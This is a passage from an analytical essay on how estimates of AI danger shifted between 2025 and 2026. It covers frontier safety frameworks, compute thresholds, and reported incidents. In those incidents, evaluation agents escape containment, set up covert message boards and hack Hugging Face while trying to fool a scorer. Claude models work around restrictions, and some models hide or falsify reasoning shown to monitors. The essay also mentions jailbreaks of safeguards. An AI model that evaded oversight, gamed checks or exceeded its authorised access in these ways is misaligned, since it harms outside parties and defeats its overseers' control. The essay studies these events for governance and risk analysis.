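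No mass-casualty biological attack has followed, but this is very weak evidence that the models are harmless, because such attacks are rare even without AI. If one would otherwise occur every 50 years on average, the chance of none in 18 months is 97 percent, and it would be 94 percent if AI had doubled the rate. The safeguards also make the record harder to interpret, because hardly anyone outside the companies has used these models without them. The lack of attacks could mean that the models are harmless even without safeguards, that the safeguards worked, or that too little time has passed.

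Anthropic has since lowered its danger threshold for biology. In June 2026 it stopped answering most biology and chemistry requests with its newest public model. For years it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, its models had outperformed specialised programs at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although nobody had trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

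### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 than OpenAI had with GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The model could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. It wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

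People outside the company had noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports used to be so obviously wrong that they were funny, but that "the world switched" about a month before he spoke.

Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws. Eleven, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined as partners in Project Glasswing, and more than 40 others that maintained critical software also got access. Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to offer models this powerful to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

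Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters on a wide range of requests, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it probably could not rule out such tricks, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for it to catch attackers first.

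Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 without the cyberattack filters, only to the Glasswing partners. Its stated threshold therefore had not changed since April, and the company believed it had met its own condition. The two months may also have lowered the danger directly, because later attackers could not use the flaws that partners had repaired. They could still attack new software and exploit undiscovered flaws.

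On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it had to suspend access for everyone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the first public model of its class was offline within three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the method found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it objected that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would return the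 next day.

If Anthropic understood the government's concern correctly, the two sides were judging the same jailbreak by different standards. Anthropic asked how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do, and concluded that it added almost nothing. Officials may have asked whether the safeguards held, in which case any successful jailbreak would have worried them. So a company and its own government could disagree about a release within three days, even though they had tested the safeguards together beforehand.

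Mythos gives the least reason of these cases to think the original fear was wrong, because the flaws and exploits were real. AI-assisted cyberattacks also rose in the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to call the release harmless, whether or not Fable 5 contributed to them.

### How the companies rewrote their rules

Companies' frontier safety frameworks are better evidence of drift than single releases, because readers can compare successive versions. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. All three have since revised them.

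OpenAI's April 2025 revision covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI had not yet worked out what the safeguards for Critical would be, so the revision required it to halt development of such a model until it had. OpenAI judged that none of its models had reached Critical.

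In the revision, OpenAI also dropped persuasion, one of the original risk categories, which covered models that could change people's beliefs or manipulate them. The company argued that these risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. It still banned political manipulation in its general rules, but it offered no test showing that persuasive models were safer than it had thought. Five months later Google DeepMind, with much the same public evidence, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

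OpenAI also split up its old category for autonomous models. It kept AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, as a capability with High and Critical thresholds. It moved long-range autonomy and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help to a list for further study, because it did not think its account of how they would cause severe harm was mature enough. These abilities matter a great deal for loss of control, but for now they have no such thresholds.

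Another clause in the revision allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

There is a reasonable argument for this clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm than before while inconveniencing just as many honest users. But if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all. Each company would need to stay only a little safer than that one, and could truthfully say that its own change added little risk.

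Other parts of the framework make this kind of slide less likely. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons, so the help doesn't seem smaller just because last year's model offered nearly as much. It also wrote that harms which have never happened may still call for significant safeguards. These provisions protect the thresholds fairly well against gradual loosening, but they give less protection to the safeguards tied to those thresholds.

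In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The change probably had more to do with competition than with a new belief about the danger, since a company that pauses alone risks losing ground to rivals. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and on 4 June, according to the Internet Governance Project, it revived the idea of a pause on the grounds that self-improving AI systems could make people more likely to lose control. It would have had little reason to do either if it had stopped believing in the danger. Anthropic seems to want restraint that its competitors share, as one would expect from Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

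| Change | Effect | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Looser | A narrower definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI moves autonomous replication to further study, April 2025 | Looser for now | Account of the harm not yet mature |
| OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, April 2025 | Possibly looser | Competition |
| Anthropic and OpenAI add biological safeguards without proof, May to July 2025 | Stricter | Rising test results |
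| Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, September 2025 | Stricter | Its research on how models manipulate people |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral pause, February 2026 | Looser | Competition |
| Anthropic blocks most biology requests on its top public model, June 2026 | Stricter | Test results and fear of well-resourced attackers |

This small set of revisions gives a mixed result on Barkett and colleagues' test of whether changes follow safety information or competition. The stricter changes mostly followed evidence about what models could do. The looser ones were based on definitions or on what competitors might do, and none followed a finding that a feared capability was harmless.

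OpenAI revised its safety framework three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's own. The timing suggests competition, but OpenAI also made the revision because models were becoming more autonomous, which was new safety information. Dates alone can't separate the influence of competition from that of new safety information. Companies' stated reasons help, but companies have an interest in giving respectable ones.

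### Thresholds measured in computing power

Governments drew their first lines using the measure that the pause letter had suggested. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and makers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

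Crossing these thresholds triggers reports and safety work, and neither government claimed that catastrophe begins there. A threshold can also disappear without new evidence about the danger, as the American one did when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day in office. California then used the same figure of 10²⁶ in a state law that September. A test of why thresholds change needs to account for changes of government as well as safety evidence and commercial rivalry.

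When a law sets its threshold in computing power, the level of capability it allows can also rise while the number stays the same, without any official deciding that it should. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of training, and OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. If efficiency doubled every year, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²⁶ operations in late 2023. A developer could then match the capability that first alarmed legislators with an eighth of the computation, and stay well under the limit.

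Some early proposals set the threshold too low. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. Meta had already released Llama 2, which took more than 10²³ operations to train, for anyone to download. Llama 2 and many stronger models have since circulated for years without causing a catastrophe, so anyone who believed the danger might begin near the bottom of that range has good reason to raise their estimate.

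### The charge of crying wolf

By late 2024 Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, was describing "a crying wolf problem" among advocates of AI safety. He said people were discounting the advocates' warnings because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that began with GPT-2 and that he suspects is a business strategy. He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement at OpenAI, went on to found Anthropic. When Anthropic declared Mythos too dangerous to release, the press was alarmed and the company's valuation jumped. Two months later, it added some guardrails and began selling a model of the same class.

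A company can profit from warning that its product is dangerous, which is a good reason not to take its word for it, but the warning may still be right. In this case, software maintainers could check the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Willison, quoted by The Decoder, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that the caution was probably warranted this time. Marcus has a stronger case about the speed of the release. Anthropic wanted to launch Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, and outsiders had only its account and a few weeks of testing to judge whether two months had been long enough.

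The Internet Governance Project complains instead that most people who once predicted extinction have retreated to predicting mass unemployment, while American unemployment stood at only 4.3 percent. If so, they would have abandoned a failed prediction without admitting it. But the group's own example is evidence against this, since it concedes that when Anthropic revived the idea of a pause, the underlying concern was the same as in 2023, that people would lose control of AI.

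Defenders of the warnings reply that most of them were about systems that did not yet exist. OpenAI feared spam from GPT-2 and worse from its successors, and the pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Defenders also distinguish calling for precautions from predicting disaster without them. Most of the dates that people did give have not yet passed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, estimated in 2023 that AI would outsmart people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2043.

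Successful prevention also makes the record harder to interpret. Programmers spent years repairing software that would have misread dates from 1 January 2000. When little went wrong that night, many people concluded that there was never a problem. If Anthropic's filters stop a serious cyberattack, the public may never hear of it, and Fable 5 will look like another false alarm.

However, if every warning is about the next system, no release can count against the warnings, and listeners have some reason to lose patience. People who issue warnings can avoid this by saying in advance what they expect to see. OpenAI did so for self-improvement. Its Critical threshold includes AI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Observers could tell whether this had happened. If it did, and people kept control without relying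 on special safeguards, those who had feared that level would have to raise their estimate of the danger threshold.

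## The AI incidents of 2026 and the return of concern

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Criminals had misused AI before, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out by themselves a serious attack that nobody had asked for.

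### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, now publicly available, was responsible for a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to work separately had found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system and to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports an alert on 27 June.

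| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking others for a missing file | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the people who handled the July outage did not grasp what it meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
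| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity crashed the shared system | Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got back online, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 21 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led investigators to the agents, and OpenAI stopped the evaluation and admitted responsibility |

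*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They already had a way to produce the exam's answers without doing the work, and were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI later found that its version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

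The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and got into a few accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Some agents refused to join, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it doubted that the attack was allowed, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

In METR's outside investigation, three people worked at OpenAI for six days in total and examined only the events of 7 to 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself, though the company had little reason to invent warnings that it had missed.

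### What the earlier record had missed

The harm was limited, but the incident shows that AI's safety record had looked better than it was. At the start of July, an outsider would have counted no escapes, although agents had been getting onto the internet without permission for more than a month. OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened, and Hugging Face discovered it first.

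Other companies soon reported incidents too. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Meta reported a similar case in early August. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

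In one of those cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and other press coverage reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so even a model well below the most capable can do something unwanted in the outside world.

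When medical reviewers hear that a drug caused no harm, they ask how hard anyone looked. AI developers had not looked very hard for harm from their systems. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its most advanced training runs, but not the evaluations in which the agents escaped. Part of the gradual rise in threshold estimates before July may therefore have been based on months that seemed more harmless than they were.

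Most of the earlier record also concerned products the public could use, whereas these incidents happened in testing or internal use. Withholding a dangerous model from the public avoids one kind of risk, but the model may still do harm while its makers are finding out what it can do.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. For eleven days it was not directing the agents and did not know what they were doing, which arguably meets the European Union's definition. The incident does not meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because once staff noticed, they stopped the evaluation and locked the research model away.

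### Warning shot or contained accident

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the attack "an unprecedented event", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. If the incident was a warning shot, the agents came close to doing much worse, and people should lower their estimates of the danger threshold.

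The economist Tyler Cowen thought that people were overlooking the reassuring evidence. In *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the incident gave people reason to worry more because it happened sooner and more dramatically than expected. But he also saw two reasons to worry less. A Chinese AI system seemed to have defended Hugging Face well, and as far as anyone could tell, "absolutely no one was harmed". Cowen considered the net effect indeterminate.

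In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejected both reassuring points. Hugging Face used the Chinese model to analyse the attack after the attackers had taken what they wanted, so the model had not defended anything. On the lack of harm, Alexander compared the incident to the first light rain at the edge of a hurricane. The rain confirms that the storm is real, but its lightness is little evidence of how strong the storm is at the centre. He argued that people already know how much damage hacking can do, so one mild case should barely change their view.

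Cowen's point about harm has some force, because a run of harmless escapes is evidence that most escapes are harmless. Suppose there have been five harmless escapes, and that before them every possible share of harmful escapes was equally likely. Laplace's rule then puts the chance that the next escape does serious harm at 1 in 7. The chance that at least one of the next five does serious harm is about 45 percent, down from 83 percent before the first five. But if escapes become three times as common, so that 15 occur instead of five, the chance is 71 percent. The calculation also assumes that later escapes resemble earlier ones, whereas in Alexander's hurricane example they get worse.

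The better argument for reassurance is that the incident showed how capable models behave under weak safeguards, and the remedy is to strengthen them. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the computer systems around it during the exam. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In the earlier notation, *s* was low, so the incident is weaker evidence about how dangerous the same model would be with good safeguards.

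But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this attack, so detecting the same attack in hindsight was an easy test. A harder test came on 20 September, after weeks of work on containment, when another research model got out of a restricted training environment. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the model had reached a public chatbot service. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch had also failed. This second escape makes it harder to blame the July incident on one badly protected exam.

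Some people who worry about AI also urged caution in interpreting the incident. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its makers intend. If so, the incident could not show that such training fails. He feared that people would overclaim and "look foolish when more evidence comes out". His point applies better to the research model than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part but later became a public product.

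Others doubted that OpenAI was sorry. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, called the stronger claim that the attack was a marketing stunt "ridiculous". The order of events supports him, since Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI could still have described a real failure in flattering terms. Alexander notes that Hugging Face also had an interest in the story, because it benefits when people see openly available models as good defenders.

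As in the near-miss experiments, people could describe the same event as a disaster that almost happened or as one that did not. The event should also change their minds more if they had thought it far-fetched than if they had thought it nearly certain. Altman's reaction puzzled Alexander, because writers on AI risk had predicted this kind of incident for years.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

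OpenAI acted as if the danger was closer than it had believed. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then gradually restored these activities. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of the two thresholds in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

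On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now required monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools in training or evaluations, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

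OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI did not redefine Critical as Astra approached it, as a company whose threshold estimate was drifting upward might have done. It still had some freedom in applying the definition. Platformer had reported in July that safety experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack already met it. By calling Astra the first, OpenAI implied that the July research model had fallen short.

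The escape on 20 September led to a broader pause in training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as Thiokol's engineers had expected before the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power.

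The same day, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI acted on test results, before the model had harmed anyone. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

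OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Frontier training had resumed without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal model use that involves tools, because it learned that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI had thus lowered its estimate of what a model could safely do without such protections, but it still thought it could build more capable models with them.

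### Calls to slow down

In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed *Pacing The Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 percent.

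Four days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, quotes him as having "become convinced" over the previous few months that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that capabilities had to advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up. He promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and asked for antitrust exemptions so that American companies could slow down together. He wanted a limited slowdown, to avoid giving Chinese models an advantage. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea in principle. The technology newsletter Stratechery, in a summary headed *Hugging Face*, dismissed it as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI".

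By late November, the worry inside the companies had grown more specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

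Worried employees have more reason than contented ones to speak to a reporter, so two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common the worry is. The companies did not dispute that the problem was serious. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and rejected keeping the best models in-house as a solution: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The attack on Hugging Face supports that reply, since the model mainly responsible had never been released.

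### Where danger begins and how soon AI gets there

Many of these warnings are about when danger will arrive, and a person can come to expect danger sooner without changing their threshold estimate. Suppose AI capability is at 60, the estimated threshold is 80, and capability rises by 10 points a year. Danger is then two years away. If progress doubles to 20 points a year, danger is one year away, with the threshold estimate still at 80. If progress stays at 10 points a year but the estimate falls to 70, danger is also one year away. A forecast of "one year" alone therefore doesn't show whether the person expects faster progress or a lower threshold.

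Amodei's best-known warning was of this kind. ABC News reports his fear that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. He mainly feared that capability was rising faster than safeguards, which he could believe without thinking any particular level of capability more dangerous than he had a year earlier.

In August, by contrast, OpenAI addressed where danger begins, saying that loss-of-control incidents were possible at "today's model capabilities" if safeguards were inadequate. This was a marked change from April 2025, when it had set long-range autonomy aside for further study. Fifteen months later, its own agents had shown how such abilities might begin to cause severe harm.

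Hubinger's figure depends on both beliefs and on how good the safeguards become. It doesn't show by itself that he had grown more worried, because that would require an earlier estimate from him for comparison.

The employees in Mills's report seem to hold both kinds of belief. They think AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and some also have in mind a level of capability at which it becomes dangerous. One researcher told her that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", after which many existing safety methods would stop working. Mills reports that internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Slowing down helps control catch up if people use the time to improve safeguards. If no safeguard would work above the level the researcher described, slowing down only postpones the danger.

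### What surveys show

Public concern rose sharply in early September. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, dated 9 September. In it, 64 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The journalist Joe Weisenthal described the firm's results over time as "a year's worth of changing attitudes about AI in one week". Blue Rose works mainly for Democrats, and a technology think tank had criticised its earlier AI polling for leading questions. A leading question would inflate the 64 percent, but it would distort the change over time much less if the wording stayed the same.

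The timing suggests that Coxon's warning raised concern more than the attack on Hugging Face had, since the attack had already been public for seven weeks. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Coxon's post on X drew 142 million views within about a day and a half. The poll was taken too early to reflect any effect of Amodei's essay.

Other polls found similar levels of concern. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, published by Our World in Data in November 2026, includes a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Each of these figures comes from a single poll, so only the Blue Rose series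 is direct evidence of a rise.

Someone who puts the danger threshold at 65 and someone who puts it at 95 could both worry that AI will "eventually" threaten humanity. The polls therefore show that most Americans believe a threshold exists, but give little idea of where they think it lies.

There is even less evidence about experts. In April and May 2026, before the incidents, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform top professionals in all mainly non-physical work. The median expert answered 2050, assuming that it happened this century. This is a forecast of capability, and a person could give it while believing that AI becomes dangerous much earlier or never.

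Some observers, including Cowen and the technology journalist Franzen, did not become more worried. Writing two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, Franzen argued that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. He in effect sees no danger threshold for deliberate extermination by AI, because he thinks the danger falls as intelligence rises, which is the opposite of Bostrom's treacherous turn. He worries much more about people using AI to harm one another, and no number of escaped agents would directly test that belief.

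### Which way estimates are moving

The events of 2026 show that estimates of the danger threshold do not always rise. OpenAI concluded that its existing models could cause a loss of control without better safeguards. It kept its Critical threshold unchanged when a model reached it, and it cancelled a release. Concern rose among the public and many people at AI companies, though a sceptical minority did not change its view.

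Part of the remaining disagreement comes from unequal access to information. VandeHei and Allen note that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data for future models months ahead. Outsiders learned in August what OpenAI's agents had been doing in May. In the meantime, an outsider could reasonably have raised their estimate of the danger threshold because another spring had seemed quiet, while an insider who started with the same beliefs but had more information would have lowered theirs.

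Access to secret models does not fully explain why AI company staff and the public disagree. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared its own staff with American adults, both polled in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mostly about how fast it would progress. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. Insiders also disagree with one another about whether to stop training.

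The drop in the estimated danger threshold since July looks more like a temporary fall than a permanent reversal. Lowering the estimate can be sound learning, just as raising it can, and the second escape and the failed alignment tests gave OpenAI new reasons for caution after the first shock. But five months is too short to show whether the concern will survive a long quiet period. The best early sign may be what happens to the monitoring, which uses a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. If it finds little for a year, OpenAI will have to decide whether the monitoring is unnecessary or is working.

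## Why two states can draw different lessons from the same record

Two governments can watch the same harmless year of AI progress and end it with estimates of the danger threshold that are further apart, because one state's estimate rose faster. This can happen if they started with different beliefs or interpret a harmless year differently. It can also happen if one knows of incidents that the other never heard about, or has more to gain from believing that danger is distant.

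### Different starting beliefs

Even states that reason perfectly from identical evidence can reach increasingly different estimates. Suppose two states put the danger threshold at 5 when capability is at 0, and both learn by truncation. One holds the uniform prior from 0 to 10, and the other holds the heavy-tailed Lomax prior. After capability safely reaches 4, their estimates are 7 and 13, a gap of 6. After it safely reaches 8, they are 9 and 21, a gap of 12.

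The two states started with the same estimate but gave different probabilities to very high thresholds, a difference that a single number does not show. The doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe differ in a similar way. Each time a more capable system proves harmless, people who hold the replacement doctrine should become surer that there is no threshold, while people who hold the extinction doctrine can't raise their estimate much beyond superintelligence, however long systems remain harmless.

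Harmless progress can also close the gap between two states' estimates and then reverse it. In the next example, one state begins with an exponential prior and expects the threshold to be at 2. The other thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20.

| Level safely reached | Estimate, exponential prior | Estimate, uniform prior | Estimate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
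| 16 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 18 | 20 | 19 | 1, in the other direction |

The state that was far more worried at the start ends up with the higher estimate of the threshold, because it never ruled out thresholds above 20. Even at level 16, where their estimates are equal, the two states can disagree about whether to go on. The state with the exponential prior puts the chance of disaster in the next unit of capability at 39 percent, and the other puts it at 25 percent.

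A real government would probably have given up the exponential prior long before level 16, because that prior gave only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting that far without disaster. Truncation does not determine what a government should believe once the record has discredited its prior. The government might adopt a slightly more relaxed view or decide that the whole worry was misconceived, and two equally surprised governments could choose differently.

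### Disagreement about what the evidence means

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that people can watch the same evidence forever and still disagree if they are even slightly unsure how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given claim were true. Economists often assume that people who share enough experience will come to agree, whatever they believed at first, because anyone who has not ruled out the truth will eventually learn it from informative evidence. That argument depends on people knowing how likely the evidence would be under each claim.

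A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with AI. Governments A and B both start out thinking that a family of AI models is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. They expect safe models to pass about 90 percent of safety tests and unsafe models about 50 percent. But each also allows a small chance that the pass rate will turn out to be 99 percent:

| If the models are | Possible pass rate | Probability given by A | Probability given by B |
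|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Safe | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| Unsafe | 50% | 99% | 96% |
| Unsafe | 99% | 1% | 4% |

B thinks a nearly perfect score is more likely to come from unsafe models that recognise tests than from safe ones, and A thinks the opposite. This hardly matters at first. After ten passes in a row, A is 97 percent sure that the models are safe and B is 91 percent sure. But after 100 tests with 99 passes, A's confidence has fallen to 68 percent and B's to 21 percent. Both now believe that the true pass rate is 99 percent, so they agree on how the next test will probably go, but they disagree about what the result would show about safety. More tests of the same kind would leave A at about 67 percent and B at about 20 percent. If both had initially thought a 99 percent pass rate a thousand times less likely, they would have agreed for longer but ended up just as far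 apart.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even an arbitrarily small doubt about how to read the evidence can produce large and lasting disagreement. They also show that beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. Not every small doubt causes lasting disagreement. In their main example, disagreement lasts if the probability people give to surprising results falls off slowly, as in the Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off quickly, as in the normal distribution.

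Too many good results can make someone suspicious. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president deciding on a promotion, who has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it would impress her, and five would impress her more, but if the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal. A government could similarly start to doubt a safety test that AI models never fail.

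### An incident that reassures one side and alarms the other

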